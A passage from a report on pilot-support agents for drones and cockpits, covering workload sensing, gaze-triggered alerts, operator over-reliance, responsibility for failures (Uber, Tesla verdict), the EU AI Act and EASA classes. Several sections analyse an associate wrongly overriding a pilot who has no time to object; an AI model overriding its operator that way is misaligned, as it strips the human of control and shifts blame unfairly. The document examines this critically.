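| Pupil size | 8 fighter pilots, four short laboratory tasks | Which kind of task the pilot was doing, in most cases | Could not tell an easy version from a hard one |
| Heartbeat | 10 students, simulated flight at five levels of difficulty | Heart rate rose with self-rated workload on average | The relationship varied greatly between people |
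| Changes in behaviour | 6 air force pilots, low flying while classifying images | Busy pilots let their height slip, put off images or dealt with them in batches | Not every pilot did so, and some did so under light load |
| Task model | 8 fighter pilots, six realistic missions | Which tasks the pilot was probably working on | Missed much of what made a task stressful |

The pupil measurements correctly classified a task as easy or hard about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Heart rate had an average correlation of 0.52 with self-rated workload, but this ranged from 0.98 to −0.37 among the nine participants with usable data, so some people's heart rates tended to fall as they felt busier. Heart rate could distinguish the easiest level from the two hardest, but not adjacent levels. An associate that used heart rate to decide when to take over would work for some pilots but badly misjudge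 the workload of others.

It is also unclear what such measurements should match. The students rated the last level hardest, yet held their height better in it than in the previous three levels, possibly because flying close to the ground gave them something to look at. An associate relying on their ratings would have offered the most help with a flying task they were doing comparatively well.

The task model gives planning the same workload score whether the pilot is adjusting a route at leisure or reacting to a missile site that has just appeared, although the pilots found surprises among the most stressful parts of a mission. Mund concludes that the model can at most predict future critical situations and is poorly suited to detecting current overload. He therefore proposes combining it with heart rate, so that the model identifies the task and the heart rate shows whether the workload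 has risen. If the pilot is busy, the system would put routine messages unrelated to the current task on a display for later. The combined system is still a proposal, and the experiments tested only its parts.

### Alerts that follow the pilot's gaze

Estimating what a pilot has noticed is a narrower problem than estimating workload. Schwerd and Schulte (2021), in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, built a system for this that uses cameras to follow the pilot's eyes. Whenever the pilot looks at an instrument, the software stores the value on it. It then compares this with the current value and calculates a deviation:

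D = 1 − e^(−d/c)

Here d is the difference between the current value and the value the pilot last saw, and c is a difference large enough to matter for the task. D is zero when the two values match and approaches 1 as the gap grows. For speed, Schwerd and Schulte set c at 30 knots, and a computer voice alerted the pilot if D stayed above 0.6 for more than two seconds. If the speed was 300 knots when the pilot last looked and is now 320, D is 0.49 and there is no alert. At 330 knots, D is 0.63, and the voice calls out the speed unless the pilot looks within two seconds.

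Ten pilots tried the system in a fast-jet simulator. Half were professionals, and their experience ranged from 500 to 29,000 flight hours. After about an hour of training, they flew once without alerts and once with them. They had to hold a given altitude and speed and follow a route, but could see only its next leg. Gusts disturbed the altitude and speed, messages set new targets, and two system warnings appeared in each flight. Poor visibility forced the pilots to rely on their instruments. The table shows the average time they took to look at the right display after a change.

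| What changed | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.93 s | 0.83 s |
| Speed | 1.25 s | 1.09 s |
| Route | 1.01 s | 1.70 s |
| System warning | 3.96 s | 1.23 s |
| New message | 7.93 s | 3.18 s |

The pilots held their speed significantly better with alerts. Their altitude errors fell and their route errors rose, but neither change was statistically significant. The alerts made little difference to typical response times because pilots usually looked before an alert could sound. They mainly reduced the rare long lapses. For system warnings, the standard deviation of response times fell from 11.9 seconds to 0.9. One would want this benefit from an associate, but the result rests on only 20 warnings in each condition.

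Practice may explain part of the improvement, since every pilot flew without alerts first. The trial also compared the system only with flying unaided. A simple alarm that sounded whenever the speed left its permitted range, wherever the pilot was looking, might have worked as well, so the benefit of tracking the pilot's gaze remains unproven.

The pilots disliked the system. Most thought they performed worse with it and that it increased their workload and frustration. Nobody had explained to them what triggered the alerts, and many alerts came when the aircraft was flying correctly. Most said they had not changed their behaviour, which suggests that they tried to ignore the voice. Much of the other evidence on associates consists of pilots' opinions, but in this trial those opinions contradicted the speed measurements. A trial that measures only whether pilots felt supported can therefore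 miss a real benefit or report one that does not exist.

### False alarms and missed interventions

The gaze system gave false alarms partly because it assumed that pilots did not know about anything they had not looked at. Route changes always came at a waypoint, so pilots could expect them without checking the map. The assumption worked better for gusts, which were unpredictable. Schwerd and Schulte recommend a longer delay for predictable changes. They also describe an earlier system by Lounis and colleagues that compared pilots' gaze with a database of standard patterns. Its spoken alerts redirected attention to the instruments but did not improve performance, and pilots complained of false alarms.

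A missed intervention is harder for the pilot to notice than a false alarm, because the associate stays silent, just as it does when nothing is wrong. This can happen when a pilot looks straight at a number without taking it in, and the software resets the deviation to zero. Eye trackers can also confuse instruments that are close together, as they are in most real cockpits.

False alarms can outnumber useful alerts even when an associate is accurate. Suppose that 1,000 important changes occur over many flights and the pilot overlooks 10. The associate flags 9 of those 10, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 that the pilot noticed, which is about 50. Only 9 of its 59 alerts, or 15%, are for changes the pilot missed. The pilot may reasonably start to ignore the alerts, including the useful ones.

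Waiting can improve this ratio. If the associate delays its alerts, the pilot may visibly respond to 900 of the 990 changes in the meantime, and the associate can rule these out. Five per cent of the remaining 90 is four or five false alarms, so about two-thirds of the alerts are now useful. This is a strong argument for late intervention, and it does not depend on any theory about complacency. However, waiting leaves the pilot less time to act on the useful alerts, and the helicopter crews already felt short of time in many cases.

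### Relying on being corrected

An associate can also weaken the monitoring it is meant to support. Suppose a pilot overlooks one threat in 20 and the associate independently misses one in 10. Together they miss one in 200. If the pilot stops looking and relies on the associate's warnings, one threat in 10 is missed, twice as many as when the pilot worked alone.

A later trial shows a small sign of this. *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, by Schwerd and Schulte (2023), describes 12 kinds of prompt, which the researchers chose after interviewing eight fighter pilots about the decisions they make in flight. Three fighter pilots then tried them in a simulator. This time, the researchers trained the pilots for two hours and explained every prompt in advance. The pilots rated the system positively, especially the markings on the map, although they disliked prompts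 that did not require them to do anything. But in a few situations, they did not monitor one of the displays because they relied on the spoken messages for the same information.

The same pilots ignored the prompts when workload was high. The system also produced more prompts then, because a pilot concentrating on one demanding task loses track of everything else. Pilots who behave this way rely on the associate when they could manage alone, but not when they need its help. Three pilots are far too few to show how common this is. Schwerd and Schulte suggest holding back less urgent prompts until the pilot has finished the task, and using stronger interruptions for critical ones.

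To limit reliance, designers build associates to help late and as little as possible, as in the Munich drone associate. After an alert, the pilot still has to find and enter the solution, which keeps the work active in Endsley and Kiris's sense. Because the associate is usually silent, the pilot also has less reason to leave routine checks to it.

This reply is plausible but incomplete. A pilot who learns that a late alert always comes in time may wait for it. Silence is also ambiguous, because it may mean either that the pilot is coping or that the associate has failed to detect the problem.

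Only long use can show which effect is stronger, but the trials of associates have lasted hours or days. Schwerd and Schulte also point out that most laboratory experiments, including their own 2021 trial, use people with no training in how the system adapts. Real operators would have this training, which might change their behaviour for better or worse. A useful study would record how often pilots check their displays in the first month and again after six months, then have them fly without the associate. If they miss more threats than a comparable group who never had it, the associate has made them dependent.

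### When the associate is outside its competence

The operator is the first check on an associate, but may have little time to assess its advice because the associate steps in when the operator is overloaded or has missed something. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA report by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), recounts two airline emergencies that show how hard this assessment can be, although neither aircraft had an associate.

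In September 2007, an American Airlines MD-82 had an engine fire shortly after taking off from St. Louis. A warning light had come on just before, but the pilots were unsure what it meant and did not consult the checklist for it. They later interrupted the engine-fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were turning back. Investigators found that the delay in critical steps, including shutting off the fuel to the burning engine, contributed to further failures. An associate that detected the unfinished checklist and alerted the crew could have helped.

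In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart after take-off from Singapore. Debris damaged the hydraulics, electrics, fuel system, brakes and flight controls. The aircraft's alerting system displayed a long list of warnings and actions, and often prompted the crew to repeat steps they had already completed. Meanwhile, a fuel leak was putting the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually set the list aside and worked out what was still functioning, which allowed them to plan a successful emergency landing.

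These crews would look alike to an associate that compares a crew's actions with the prescribed procedure, because both were overloaded and had left required steps undone. Skipping those steps was a mistake in St. Louis but the right decision on the Qantas flight. An associate that pressed both crews to finish their checklists would have helped the St. Louis crew and hindered the Qantas crew. To tell the cases apart, it would need to detect that the procedure no longer suited the damaged Qantas aircraft, but its model is least likely to include combinations of failures that nobody foresaw.

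The Munich researchers propose an associate that recognises its limits and then stays silent, which would cover some of these situations. Software can detect that a sensor has failed or that the aircraft's state matches nothing in its model, but not an error that looks normal by its own measurements, such as when a pilot looks at a warning without taking it in. A second program could check the first, but if it uses the same cameras and task model, it will tend to make the same mistakes.

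Displaying the associate's estimates, as the buttons in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did, gives the operator a better chance of catching an error. An associate for a drone pilot could display its estimate that the pilot has not seen the air-defence site. The pilot could then see at a glance why an alert had appeared and dismiss it with one press. This works only when the pilot has time to look. In a two-person crew, the other pilot may have time, but a pilot flying alone has to check the associate just after it has classified them as overloaded.

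## Who is responsible when the joint system causes harm?

A pilot flying alone may have no time to check the associate, yet still have to explain afterwards why the drone flew into range of the air-defence site. An inquiry into the loss has to separate four questions: who caused it, who had the authority to prevent it, who had the ability to prevent it, and who should answer for it. Authority means being allowed to act, and ability means having the information, skill and time to do so. One person flying a simple aircraft by hand is often the answer to all four questions, but when agents are added, the answers tend to differ from one another.

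The table applies the questions to four failures. In the first two the drone has only a delegate, and in the others the pilot also has an associate.

| Failure | What causes the harm | Who may prevent it | Who is able to prevent it | Who probably answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delegate flies a wrong order | The pilot's order | The pilot | The pilot, if the map shows the danger in time | The pilot |
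| The delegate misreads a correct order | The delegate's interpretation | The pilot, with a new order | The pilot, if the display shows the mistake in time; the developer, before the flight | The pilot and the developer |
| The associate fails to warn | The pilot's wrong or missing command, which the associate does not catch | The pilot and the associate | Perhaps neither during the flight; the developer, before it | Mostly the pilot |
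| The associate wrongly overrides | The associate's command | The pilot, by countermanding it | The pilot, if there is time to notice; the developer, before the flight | Disputed between the pilot and the developer |

The last column is a prediction, and it may not be fair. It tends to assign responsibility to the pilot because aviation law does. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites the American rule, consistently upheld by courts, that the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. The column lists no agents because software cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so people have to answer for its part in the harm.

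The answers agree most when the delegate carries out a pilot's wrong order, which is an advantage of strict obedience apart from performance. They differ most when the associate wrongly overrides the pilot, because the pilot gave the right command, software replaced it, and the pilot's remaining authority could help only if they noticed the change in time.

### When nobody had enough control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He reasons that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as specified,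 and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. A machine that keeps learning during use undermines this arrangement, because no manual can specify what it will do next.

His main example is a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose later routes. It then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the choice of route depended on records the vehicle made after it landed.

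A drone delegate far from its pilot resembles this vehicle, but not every delegate learns. The Munich reconnaissance agent plans with stored recipes, and Matthias accepts that engineers can inspect and correct knowledge stored as explicit rules. If such an agent misreads an order, they can find the faulty rule and ask who wrote it. A delegate built on a language model is closer to Matthias's case, even if its training ends before use, because its knowledge is spread across numerical weights that nobody can read as rules.

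Critics can answer that somebody decided to put the unpredictable machine into service and is responsible for that decision. The law can also require a manufacturer to pay without proof of fault, as it can the owner of a dangerous animal. Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He grants that a manufacturer may be at fault for hiding a known danger, but separates that from responsibility for the machine's particular act. If the manufacturer disclosed the risk and society accepted it, nobody did wrong, and there is still nobody to blame for the act itself.

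This reply works for blame but not for compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although an insurer can pay a victim whether or not anyone deserves blame. He also assumes that society cannot give up learning machines. That may be true of planetary exploration, but an organisation that can fly its drones without a learning associate has chosen to take the risk and can be held responsible for that choice.

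### When the operator absorbs the blame

Elish describes a different problem, in which the public and the authorities blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. As the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could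 ice up and had begun to replace on other aircraft.

In a more recent case, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, but was looking down. According to Elish's account of the preliminary investigation, Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while it was driving, and that braking would probably have stopped the car in time. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault.

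In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

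Both the driver and Uber could have prevented this death, but only the driver faced criminal charges. She could have braked if she had been watching the road, and the company could have left the Volvo's automatic braking on or kept a second person in the car.

The driver in Tempe deserved some blame, because her job was to watch the road and police said that her phone was streaming a television show. Defenders of the prosecution could add that excusing every operator would remove a reason to pay attention, but Elish does not excuse every operator. She says that the operators' actions undoubtedly made the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant worse. She claims that operators can be blamed for more than they controlled, though this does not always happen. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the software and its manufacturer,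 because technicians saw a message that no dose had been delivered. Holding the Tempe driver alone criminally responsible is hard to reconcile with what the investigators found about Uber.

An associate's records could help or hurt a pilot when blame is assigned. A log that shows an alert at 20 seconds looks like proof that the pilot had a warning, even if the pilot was too busy to take it in. If the log also shows the pilot's gaze and estimated workload, it could support the pilot's account. Investigators therefore need the associate's estimates as well as its alerts.

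### Meaningful human control

Putting a person in the control loop does not guarantee that the person controls anything. Campaigners and diplomats began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact sense in 2018. They propose two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
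- **Tracing:** an outcome leads back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a human to operate the controls directly. A drone that has lost its data link can meet both if its orders covered the situation and the pilot understood how it would behave. A pilot who accepts every proposal without understanding any of them can fail to provide meaningful control despite approving every action.

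The two designs have different weaknesses under this test. A strict delegate's outcomes are easy to trace because it carries out the pilot's orders, but it tracks the pilot's reasons poorly when an order is a mistake. An associate that knows the objective can track those reasons better, but its interventions may be harder to trace to someone who understood them. The helicopter crews, for instance, sometimes approved of help they did not clearly understand.

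These conditions leave open whose reasons count. The pilot may want to save the drone, the commander may want the picture even if the drone is lost, and the designer may have built in a different priority. Tracing can also become a formality if an organisation simply appoints someone to sign for the system. Supporters of the conditions can reply that control comes in degrees and that engineers can at least use the conditions to identify what to improve.

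Dudek and Schulte apply this practical approach to delegation. They question whether a pilot keeps meaningful control when algorithms that nobody can interpret make decisions, and they require software that makes high-level decisions to explain them. Their own agents use behaviour trees, which are branching structures of conditions and actions, so engineers can attach an explanation to a step. Before a task starts, the agent should describe its intended actions. During the task, it can give its reasons and report any change in whether it expects to succeed. Dudek and Schulte also suggest warning the pilot when a task conflicts with the mission's objectives, which would improve tracking somewhat. They had not yet measured how such feedback affects performance and awareness, and no display can resolve a conflict between the pilot's reasons and the commander's.

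### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

Researchers connected with HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars and lorries, proposed in 2012 that designers check ability, authority, control and responsibility against one another. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than their authority and ability allow. Whoever had more control should bear more of the responsibility. The most extreme violation of these principles is a system in which the automation does everything but the human remains responsible for everything. When an agent has control, its share of responsibility belongs to the people and organisations behind it.

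If the drone's associate sends a detour at 65 seconds because it calculates that the pilot can no longer finish in time, then by that calculation the pilot cannot prevent the damage. Under the rule, the pilot's responsibility for the next few seconds should shrink, and the share of those who built and approved the associate should grow. This is awkward because employment contracts and aviation law do not change from second to second.

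HAVEit did not follow the rule completely either. In an emergency, its automation could take control because the driver was too slow to react, yet the driver could take it back. The researchers knowingly accepted this mismatch between the driver's authority and ability because the law required that drivers always be able to override the automation. The rule is still workable because its parts have different purposes. Letting a person keep more authority than ability is sometimes a sensible precaution, since the software may have misjudged what the person can do, but holding a person responsible for something they could not do is unfair however accurate the software is.

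HAVEit's procedure for returning control to the driver shows how designers can respect that limit. The automation prompted the driver to take over but kept driving until it detected clear evidence that the driver had done so, such as a button press, or hands on the wheel together with pressure on the steering or a pedal. Without that evidence, it brought the vehicle to a safe stop. The same principle would make a drone pilot responsible for a problem once the pilot has visibly responded to the alert, not from the moment it sounds. An aircraft cannot simply stop, so a drone would need another safe fallback, such as circling in a place without threats.

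### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A jury in Miami had to quantify such a division of responsibility. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. While reaching for a dropped phone, he went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

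The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67%. These shares applied only to compensation. Tesla owed about $19.5 million of the $59 million set for the loss to Benavides Leon's parents, and its share for Angulo was $23.1 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. A company with a third of the fault can therefore owe far more than a third of the compensation.

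The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists them as a restriction on where drivers can use Autopilot, a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The camera would have done part of an associate's job. In effect, the plaintiffs argued that a manufacturer that gives drivers a delegate must also do something about drivers who stop watching it.

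The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false stops, and that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding others. This last concern applies to associates too, because a company that adds alerts may fear a lawsuit for not adding overrides, and may decide to add neither. According to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, the plaintiffs answer that the driver was misled about how safe Autopilot was. If so, part of Tesla's responsibility comes from what it led him to believe, and a company can limit that risk by describing its system accurately.

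Tesla is appealing the verdict. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to reverse the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported on 9 November that Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash.

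Even if the verdict survives, another jury could divide the fault differently. But the verdict shows that a court can hold the operator mostly responsible without clearing the manufacturer.

### What European rules ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The HAVEit researchers likewise called for both ability and authority.

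These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other European safety laws cover. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the operation of electricity supply, so Article 14 will apply directly to some grid control rooms. It will not apply to the military drone, because the Act excludes military systems. Civil aircraft and cars mostly remain under their own safety laws, which lawmakers must adapt to take the Act's requirements into account.

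In a control room that Article 14 covers, an associate could help the operator oversee a delegate, for instance by pointing out an unusual command. It could not replace the operator, because the article requires human oversight. The associate would also need oversight. A last-second override would be hard to reconcile with the article if the operator had no time to reverse it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies AI applications in civil aviation in a concept paper (second issue, 2024). The paper is guidance. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The table summarises the paper's classes and adds examples from the drone scenario, treated here as if it were civil.

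| Class | Role of the AI | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps the user gather or analyse information | The associate highlights the air-defence site |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps the user choose a decision or action | The associate suggests a detour |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Carries out decisions and actions under the user's direction | The delegate flies an ordered reconnaissance task |
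| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Works with the user on a shared goal and can reallocate tasks as the situation changes | The associate takes over entering the detour from a busy pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a human who steps in when alerted | A drone replans alone and calls the pilot only when it has a problem |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts without human supervision | A drone completes its mission with nobody able to intervene |

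The agency's vocabulary can confuse readers of the Munich work, because the agency's "cooperation" is close to delegation and its "collaboration" is close to what the Munich researchers call cooperation. Still, the distinction between 2A and 2B captures the relationship between human and agent, which a simple level of automation does not.

Both designs can fall into more than one class. A delegate that only drafts a route for approval belongs in 1B, but one that keeps operating after losing its link moves towards level 3, because the pilot can no longer direct it. An associate can go from 1A to 2B within about a minute. If it can also override a pilot who has no practical chance to object, its behaviour at that moment fits level 3 better than collaboration. A developer should therefore prepare for the highest class the agent can reach, even if it rarely reaches it.

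### Is a detachable associate easier to certify?

Whether separation makes certification easier, as the Munich researchers expect, depends on what the associate is allowed to do. If an authority has already approved the drone and its control station, the developer can argue that when the associate fails, the pilot is merely back to using a system known to be safe.

This argument is strong for an associate that only displays information on a separate screen. If the screen goes blank, the pilot loses the associate's help but keeps all the controls. The authority still has to consider misleading advice, which can be worse than no advice, but it does not have to re-examine all the software that flies the drone.

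An associate that can override has to send commands to the delegate, so its errors can reach the aircraft. The MCAS accidents showed that an off switch may not help much once that happens. Engineers could keep most of the benefit of separation by placing a simple, independently checked filter between the associate and the delegate that lets through only a few kinds of command, such as a detour inside approved airspace. The authority could then examine the filter thoroughly and worry less about the associate's more complicated reasoning. However, the filter could not catch a detour that was allowed but wrong.

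If long use makes pilots dependent on the associate, they will be less attentive when it is switched off than the original approval assumed. Elish points to a similar omission in autopilot certification. Under the standards she describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if people are bad at taking over in that time, so any failure in the handover counts as the pilot's.

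Separate hardware can reduce how much software an authority has to re-examine, but the authority still has to test the pilot, the delegate and the associate together. Those tests should include wrong overrides, missed warnings, and the sudden loss of the associate after pilots have become used to it.

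## Does one design work better, or do they work best together?

Very few experiments compare delegation and associate designs directly. Most compare one new agent with older equipment or manual work, so trials of delegates and trials of associates rarely share a task or a measure. *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* found 76 articles on people who work interdependently with autonomous agents. Its definition covers any agent with some self-direction and its own role or tasks. That could include a capable delegate as easily as an associate, so these articles do not amount to a comparison of the two designs.

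A fair comparison would keep the aircraft, sensors, planning software, displays and training the same, and change only whether the agent waits for an order. If the associate also had a better route planner, its success might come from the planner rather than from taking the initiative. The choice of missions also matters, because a delegate saves work throughout a flight, while an associate is there to catch occasional mistakes. Routine missions therefore give an associate little to do, and missions full of surprises favour it.

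To test whether the designs work well together, researchers would need four conditions: no agent, each agent alone, and both agents together. The table shows invented numbers of dangerous errors per 100 flights.

| | Without an associate | With an associate |
|---|---|---|
| Without a delegate | 20 | 10 |
| With a delegate | 14 | 9 |

In this example, the combined design is the safest. But the associate prevents ten errors when it is the only agent and five when there is also a delegate, so a trial of the associate alone would overstate what it adds to the combined design. Such a trial could instead understate this if the delegate made pilots complacent and errors rose to 25, because the associate would then have more to correct.

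The Munich drone experiment with 17 officers and cadets belongs in the bottom row of the table, because it tested what an associate adds when a pilot already has a delegate. The 1998 trial of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate belongs in the top row. The two studies used different aircraft, tasks and measures, so nobody can combine their results to fill in the table.

### Giving orders or sharing out roles

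A 2019 doctoral experiment at Wright State University came closer to a head-to-head test. Twenty-four participants defended a simulated base from a control station that lets one operator manage several unmanned vehicles. Each had a teammate and a task-management display for coordinating with them. The experiment varied three factors:

| Factor | First version | Second version | Did each participant try both? |
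|---|---|---|---|
| Team structure | Operator-driven: supervisory control, with the operator directing the teammate | Role-driven: operator and teammate each have a role | Yes |
| Mission complexity | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Teammate | Human | Machine | No |

Each participant completed four 30-minute trials. With the role-driven structure, teams did better on every performance measure and workload was lower. Team performance did not differ between human and machine teammates, but all-human teams communicated more, and participants rated human teammates higher on trust and reliability.

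The result on team structure is fairly strong for an experiment of this size. Every participant worked under both structures, so differences in skill between people cannot explain it. The comparison of human and machine teammates is weaker because it used two separate groups. Each had about 12 people if the split was even, so a moderate difference in performance could easily have gone unnoticed.

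The advantage in the experiment may have come from not having to hand out every task, so the result does not show that associates work better. An associate monitors the operator and helps with the operator's own tasks, whereas a teammate with a separate role does its own. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) describe how clear responsibilities reduce the need to coordinate in teams that divide work by function, but make it hard to shift work when an unexpected bottleneck appears. If one team member inspects alarms and the other intercepts intruders, the first may have nothing to do while the second faces three intruders at once.

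A delegation design could get much of the same advantage from a standing order, such as "investigate every alarm on the north fence". The Wright State result is therefore better evidence against assigning tasks one at a time than against delegation.

### DARWIN's task display

DARWIN, a European project to support pilots who fly alone for all or part of a flight, uses software to help decide who does each task. Honeywell, DLR, the aircraft maker Pipistrel and Eurocontrol began it in June 2023, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *DARWIN*. CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN* describes digital assistants that can take on tasks, and methods for dividing the work between them and the pilot. The assistants resemble delegates, while the software that estimates the pilot's workload and reallocates tasks does part of an associate's job.

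DLR (2025) tested this idea with 19 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator between 16 June and 11 July 2025. A "teaming display" listed the current tasks and who should do each one. It could assign tasks automatically, for example according to how well the pilot was performing, and the pilot could change the assignments by hand. The researchers tested two variants:

| | Lower automation | Higher automation |
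|---|---|---|
| Reallocating a task | The display suggests a change and the pilot must agree | The change takes effect without confirmation |
| Making a decision | The pilot chooses from several options | The pilot accepts or rejects one recommendation |

The pilots faced four flight situations, once with the display and once without it. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions and studied their workload and awareness of the situation. DLR announced an initial finding that the display can support a pilot flying alone, but gave no figures and did not say which variant worked better. Even a clear difference between the variants would be hard to interpret, because they differ in two ways. Pilots might do better with the second variant because they no longer have to approve reallocations, or because they have fewer options to compare.

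DLR's *DARWIN* claims that the project's flight trials confirmed that the system reduces workload and improves awareness. DLR reports four flights with four test pilots in May 2025 but gives no measurements of either effect. The scenarios still show why a single pilot might need more than a delegate. The system gave alerts at several levels and took over tasks when the pilot acted drowsy, and it started an automatic landing when the pilot acted incapacitated. A delegate could do that only if someone had told it beforehand what to do and something else had detected the pilot's condition.

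Reallocating tasks can also create work. According to CORDIS, the project's software already predicts workload along a planned route with high accuracy, but its developers still need to account for multitasking and the effort of switching between unrelated tasks. A pilot who is comparing airports may appear to have a spare minute for a fuel check, but then need another minute to remember which airports they were still considering.

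DLR's later study of the AIR-DA assistant involved 21 commercial pilots, and researchers were still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the study. Such studies compare flights with and without the assistant, so they can show whether it is useful, but not whether the same software would have been more or less useful if it had acted only when instructed.

### The case for two separate agents

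In the combined design, delegates let a helicopter crew guide several drones without flying them, and an associate is meant to catch mistakes the crew can still make when planning for the drones and checking on them. In *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, Brand and Schulte (2021) describe an associate designed to behave like an additional crew member.

One agent could do both jobs. Heilemann and colleagues' planner agent does both for planning, and it gives the pilot a single place to send orders and receive suggestions. But the Munich researchers prefer two agents for guiding a drone, so that the pilot can count on the delegate to obey and can switch off the associate without losing the drone. If the same agent sometimes obeyed orders and sometimes questioned them, the pilot would have to work out which to expect each time.

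The two jobs also need different equipment in different places. The delegate has to be on board so that the drone can keep flying when the data link fails. The associate has to be near the pilot, where it can track their eye movements, inputs and speech. One program could run in both places, but its two halves would lose contact whenever the link failed, so each would have to be able to work alone.

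Separation should help the associate catch the delegate's errors as well as the pilot's, provided the associate and the delegate do not fail in the same way. If both used the same language model to interpret the pilot's words, they might both take "the second warehouse" to mean the same wrong building. The drone would then fly towards the building the associate expected, and the associate would have no reason to step in.

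Munich researchers were building helicopter versions by 2011. In *Managing Cockpit Crew Excess Task Load in Military Manned-Unmanned Teaming Missions*, Maiwald, Rauschert and colleagues (2011) gave each of the two crew members their own assistant and let the crew guide drones by task. They also moved some of the commander's work to the pilot flying. That change needs no new agent, so a trial would have to separate its effect from the software's to show that the agents reduced workload. Brand and Schulte's later associate supports both crew members, so it can consider both workloads when deciding how to help.

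Researchers have tried a related arrangement in civil aviation. *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot* (Cahill, Callari and colleagues, 2018) describes a virtual team member that monitors the flight and the crew and works out how to divide tasks between the crew and the automation. The crew can reject its proposals except in critical situations such as incapacitation. The European project behind it aimed to cut the accident rate by 80%. Its simulator sessions involved eight participants and then twelve, and the researchers estimated the effect on safety by asking pilots and other experts how the system would change the probabilities in an accident model. Such estimates can identify promising uses, but they cannot show that the system prevents accidents.

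The idea is still current in military research. Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026), in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, expect future crews to work with both autonomous drones and AI that helps them plan.

### The helicopter trial

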